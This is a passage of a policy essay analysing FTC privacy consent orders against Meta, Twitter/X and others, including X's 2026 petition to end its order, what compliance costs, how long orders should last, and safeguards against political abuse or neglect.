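The FTC doesn't have to wait for a court to find a breach before it seeks new terms. In May 2023 it issued an order to show cause, which required Meta to explain why the agency should not rewrite the 2020 privacy order. The FTC said that the outside assessor had found serious gaps in Facebook's privacy program, and alleged that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. It also alleged that Meta had "repeatedly violated its privacy promises", a phrase that X Corp. quotes in its petition to distinguish its own case from Meta's.

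The proposed terms went much further than the existing ones. They would have barred Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order. The launch restriction would have given the FTC the power over launches that the 2020 order lacks, although the assessor, a firm that Meta pays, would have exercised it. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to start the proceeding but questioned whether the ban on profiting from minors' data was closely enough connected to the violations.

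Meta first argued that only a federal court could change the order, because it was part of a settlement that the court had approved. Judge Kelly, who had approved the settlement, ruled against Meta in November 2023 because the FTC's order was not part of his own order. Hixson had reached a similar conclusion about X's order eleven days earlier.

Two days after Kelly's ruling, Meta sued on constitutional grounds. It argued that the FTC was acting as both prosecutor and judge, that it was denying Meta a jury, and that Congress had given the agency too much freedom to choose between its own tribunal and a court. It also objected that the president could not freely dismiss the commissioners. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the FTC proceeding while the lawsuit continued. The Supreme Court later ruled that a company accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission is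 entitled to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties. That strengthened the general argument about juries, but it may not help Meta, because the FTC was seeking to impose new duties, not collect money.

The dispute continues. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The FTC does not appear to have imposed any of the new terms in the three and a half years since it proposed them. A regulator that expects a system to change should therefore not count on rewriting the order later. It is safer to have the company agree at the start to a yearly revision of the tests and limits, with a named person to decide if the two sides can't agree.

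### The test for reopening an order

The FTC can reopen an order if the public interest or a change in "conditions of fact or of law" requires it. The agency can use that sentence of the FTC Act to demand more of a company, and a company can use it to seek release from an order.

In December 2025, the present Commission refused to release Zuckerman from his order and explained how it applies the test. He had to show a significant change that removed the need for the order or made it unfair to continue. A change the parties could have foreseen when they negotiated the order doesn't count. A petitioner who relies on the public interest needs specific facts, such as evidence that the order's costs outweigh its benefits to consumers. The FTC can also reopen an order and leave its terms unchanged.

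Zuckerman said that the order burdened his new businesses and that they had no connection with data collection. The Commission answered that these claims could not both be true. It reasoned that complying would cost little if the businesses collected little data, and that the safeguards were necessary if they collected a lot. The businesses did collect a good deal of data, and Zuckerman lost.

### X's petition

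X filed its petition in May 2026, asking the FTC to end the order immediately, or by December 31 at the latest. The petition drew nearly 80 public comments, according to MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026). William Barr, a former attorney general, supported the company and called the FTC's enforcement "weaponized". Thirteen states led by Iowa also backed X.

**New ownership.** X argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists, because its owner, directors and senior managers have all changed. It cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC released the companies that had become DC Comics and Warner Publisher Services from an order. Check My Ads and its allies found that the FTC ended that order because it was 35 years old, not because the companies had new owners. The Twitter order also expressly binds the company's "successors and assigns".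 In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden add that Musk knew what he was buying. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, makes the same argument on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which signed the joint comment with EPIC.

The dates weaken X's case even more than these replies suggest, and it is hard to see how the sale could count as unforeseeable. Musk signed the agreement to buy Twitter on April 25, 2022, and the FTC issued the order on May 26. Two commissioners mentioned the potential sale in their statement approving the order.

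X argues that the order no longer has a basis because a California appeals court, in a private lawsuit over the same conduct, held that Twitter's privacy policy did tell users that it might use their contact details for advertising. The groups reply that the state's supreme court is reviewing the case, though X points out that the review concerns only who may sue. The groups' better argument is that the FTC asks whether a reasonable person would have been misled when typing in a phone number for security, and a clause elsewhere in a long policy doesn't settle that. Twitter also gave up its right to challenge the order when it settled.

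According to X, European and state privacy laws already require most of what the order does, and X would keep its privacy program without the order. European law, for example, requires an assessment before some new services. But no other law gives the FTC an assessor it has approved, reports of data breaches, or sworn answers within fourteen days. The senators also object to taking a company's word for how it will behave when nobody is checking. X's strongest evidence is that FTI Consulting found no material noncompliance. This shows that X can comply under an order, but it is weaker evidence of what X would do without one.

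X calls the order a "loaded gun" pointed at protected speech, and gives the letter about journalists as its main example. The groups answer that the order doesn't regulate what X publishes, and that courts can deal with any misuse. The second answer is unconvincing because Hixson found that he had almost no control over individual demands. X has identified a real fault in the clause on demands, but in its petition it asks only to end the whole order, either now or in December, and doesn't propose a narrower clause.

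**AI competitiveness.** X, which shares an owner with Grok's maker, xAI, says the order takes engineers away from AI. The states that support X call the order an "outdated bureaucratic encumbrance", MediaPost reports. X's opponents reply that developing AI gives the company a new reason to exploit personal data, and that it has already trained models on users' posts without meaningful consent. They also point to the sexual images of women and children that Grok generated without consent. The images are a serious harm, but they are a weak argument for keeping this order, which covers privacy and security and does not regulate what a chatbot may produce.

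The FTC (2026) said it would vote after comments closed on July 2. The FTC Act gives it 120 days to decide a company's request based on changed conditions, so the deadline would have been in mid-September. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. Zuckerman waited 161 days for a decision.

### What the order costs

A declaration by X's head of privacy breaks down the figure of nearly $17 million. From 2022 the company spent about $15.6 million on lawyers and auditors, and about 13,000 staff hours worth roughly $1 million. The total is $16.6 million over just under four years, or about $4.2 million a year. X has more than half a billion monthly users, so this is less than one cent per user per year.

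The staff hours weaken the argument about AI. They average about 3,300 a year, less than two full-time employees would work, and not all of the staff involved were engineers. X may have a better complaint about delays to its products, but the declaration doesn't quantify them.

The senators compare the annual cost with the $44 billion that Musk paid for Twitter. That shows X can afford the order but not that the money is well spent. To judge that, the FTC would need to know several things that the petition leaves out:

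- How much went on complying, and how much on fighting the FTC? The declaration combines legal and auditor fees in one figure. The company's failed attempt to escape the order in court may account for some of it.
- What would X have spent anyway? If its privacy program would continue without the order, as it says, only the extra assessments, reports and answers count as costs of the order.
- Is the cost falling? Most of the known demands came before mid-2023, so an average over four years may overstate what X pays now.
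- What has the order prevented, and what does the FTC itself spend on it?

If another violation like the misuse of phone numbers would do $150 million of harm, the same amount as the penalty, the order would have to prevent roughly one such violation every 36 years for its benefits to match X's costs. However, the penalty is a poor measure of harm, and if the FTC's own spending were counted, the order would have to prevent violations more often.

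### How long an order should last

The FTC's twenty-year term for orders was once a reform. Its order against DC Comics' predecessor, issued in 1960, ended only because the agency had adopted a policy of presuming that competition orders should end after twenty years. In Kelley Drye's comment on the petition, Villafranco argues that the agency has not meaningfully revisited the length of its orders in decades. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which also supports X, says that twenty-year orders "lock in outdated technologies".

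But much shorter terms would have missed the violations at Twitter and Facebook. Twitter disclosed the misuse of phone numbers in October 2019, more than eight years after its first order. Facebook's first order took effect in August 2012, and most of the public heard about Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. Five-year orders would have expired before either violation was widely known. Ten years would have been enough in both cases. Two companies that are well known because their orders failed can't establish the right length for everyone.

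| How the order ends | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Meta's housing-ads settlement, four years | Both sides can plan for the end | It ends even if the company hasn't improved |
| On a date that a new complaint can push back | FTC orders, twenty years | The company has a reason to comply until the last day | A company with a clean record carries the full burden for two decades |
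| After a review that can extend it | Microsoft's decree, planned for five years; parts lasted eight and a half | The length depends on whether the work is finished | Someone has to persuade a judge to extend it |
| Early, for good performance | None of the main cases here | The company gains from improving quickly | The regulator needs reliable evidence of good performance |

To be released early from an order, a company should have to pass the regulator's own unannounced tests as well as satisfy its assessor. PwC gave Facebook favorable reports during the years when the company was allegedly breaking its order. If two clean assessments had been enough, Facebook would probably have been released before most of the public learned about Cambridge Analytica.

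The parts of an order don't all need the same term. A ban on lying to users costs an honest company almost nothing and could last twenty years. Assessments and demand letters cause most of the expense, so they could last five years and continue only if a review found a reason to extend them. The Twitter order already varies its terms on a small scale, since the duty to give managers a copy of the order lasts only five years.

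### When the government changes its mind

Rytr sells AI writing tools, one of which produced customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews in large numbers. That December, Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials. The two Republican commissioners dissented, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*.

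A year later the Commission had only two members, both Republicans, and they set the order aside. They found that the facts alleged in the complaint did not amount to a violation. The FTC reasoned that the order therefore gave consumers no benefit and unduly burdened AI innovation. With no benefit to weigh against it, any burden was undue, so the agency didn't need to measure it. Inside Privacy calls this the first FTC action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for the agency to review all its orders and seek to change or end those that unduly burden AI.

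X says the same reasoning applies to its own order "with even greater force". The comparison is weak. Rytr's order banned a product, and two commissioners had always thought the order unlawful. X's order followed the violation of an earlier one, and all four commissioners supported it, including two Republicans. The Commission also doesn't grant every petition. It refused Zuckerman's less than three weeks before it released Rytr.

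Besides the Rytr order, the FTC set aside an order on Exxon's purchase of another oil company. It had finalized that order by a vote of 3 to 2 in January 2025, four days before Trump took office (FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Reopen*). With new members, it voted 3 to 0 to set the order aside. Exxon had agreed and waived its procedural rights, so the FTC ended the order "without further process". The public gets thirty days to comment when a company petitions, but an order can end with less warning if the agency acts first and the company agrees.

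In June 2026 the Supreme Court made the agency's decisions more dependent on the president, in a case about Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the two dissenters from the Facebook settlement. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* says that, as a result, commissioners "no longer serve at a remove from presidential authority". The ruling also greatly weakens Meta's complaint that the president could not dismiss the commissioners.

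X's petition is an awkward test of this arrangement because Musk worked in Trump's administration in 2025. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that granting it would look like another politically motivated pardon. But X says an order isn't sound if it is "sound only in the hands of the exceptionally restrained", and the ruling gives it a better argument for this than it had in May. A future president who disliked Musk could now expect more obedience from the FTC, which would still have the demand clause.

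### Guarding against abuse and neglect

Officials need the freedom to ask questions that nobody foresaw when the order was written, because the system they are following keeps changing. That freedom also lets them ask about a company's politics, or ask nothing. Neglect is harder to notice than improper questions, because a company that gets an improper letter will complain, but nobody outside is likely to know when the letters stop. Under the Twitter order, officials would also stop receiving new assessments if the letters stopped.

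The main protections against abuse are a written explanation of how each question relates to a duty in the order, and a referee who can rule on objections within days. Having the commissioners vote before each letter would now add little protection from political pressure, since the president can dismiss all the commissioners.

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wants the FTC to write general rules for consent decrees before it decides X's petition. Szóka and Jung (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, call the agency the "de facto Federal Technology Commission" and have long worried about the process it uses to regulate the industry. Rules that applied to every company would make it harder to treat Musk's company better or worse than others. But they would take time to write, and a later Commission could repeal them, though more slowly than it can drop a single order.

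An order should guard against neglect by requiring as many steps as possible to happen without a request. The company would send every assessment to the regulator and publish a redacted version. Each year the regulator would publish how many demands it had made and how many answers it had reviewed. To end the order early, the regulator would have to give written reasons and take public comments, even if the company agreed.

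A settlement that matters for twenty years belongs in a court decree, because requiring a judge's approval would be a stronger barrier to loosening its terms. The drawback is that the regulator would also need the judge's approval to tighten them, which is the result Meta has sought since 2023. For an AI system, the decree could fix the duties and the end date and leave the tests and limits to the yearly revision.

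A second authority with its own rights protects against neglect by the first. When the federal government did not seek the longer extension of Microsoft's decree, a group of states did, and the judge agreed. The Justice Department has separate rights to documents from Twitter, but unlike a state attorney general, it answers to the same president as the FTC. States can also sue under their own laws. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about privacy (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). That is five times the FTC's penalty, but the state had to win a trial first. If a settlement gave a state the right to send demand letters too, the company might have to answer the same question twice, so the two authorities should have to share the answers.
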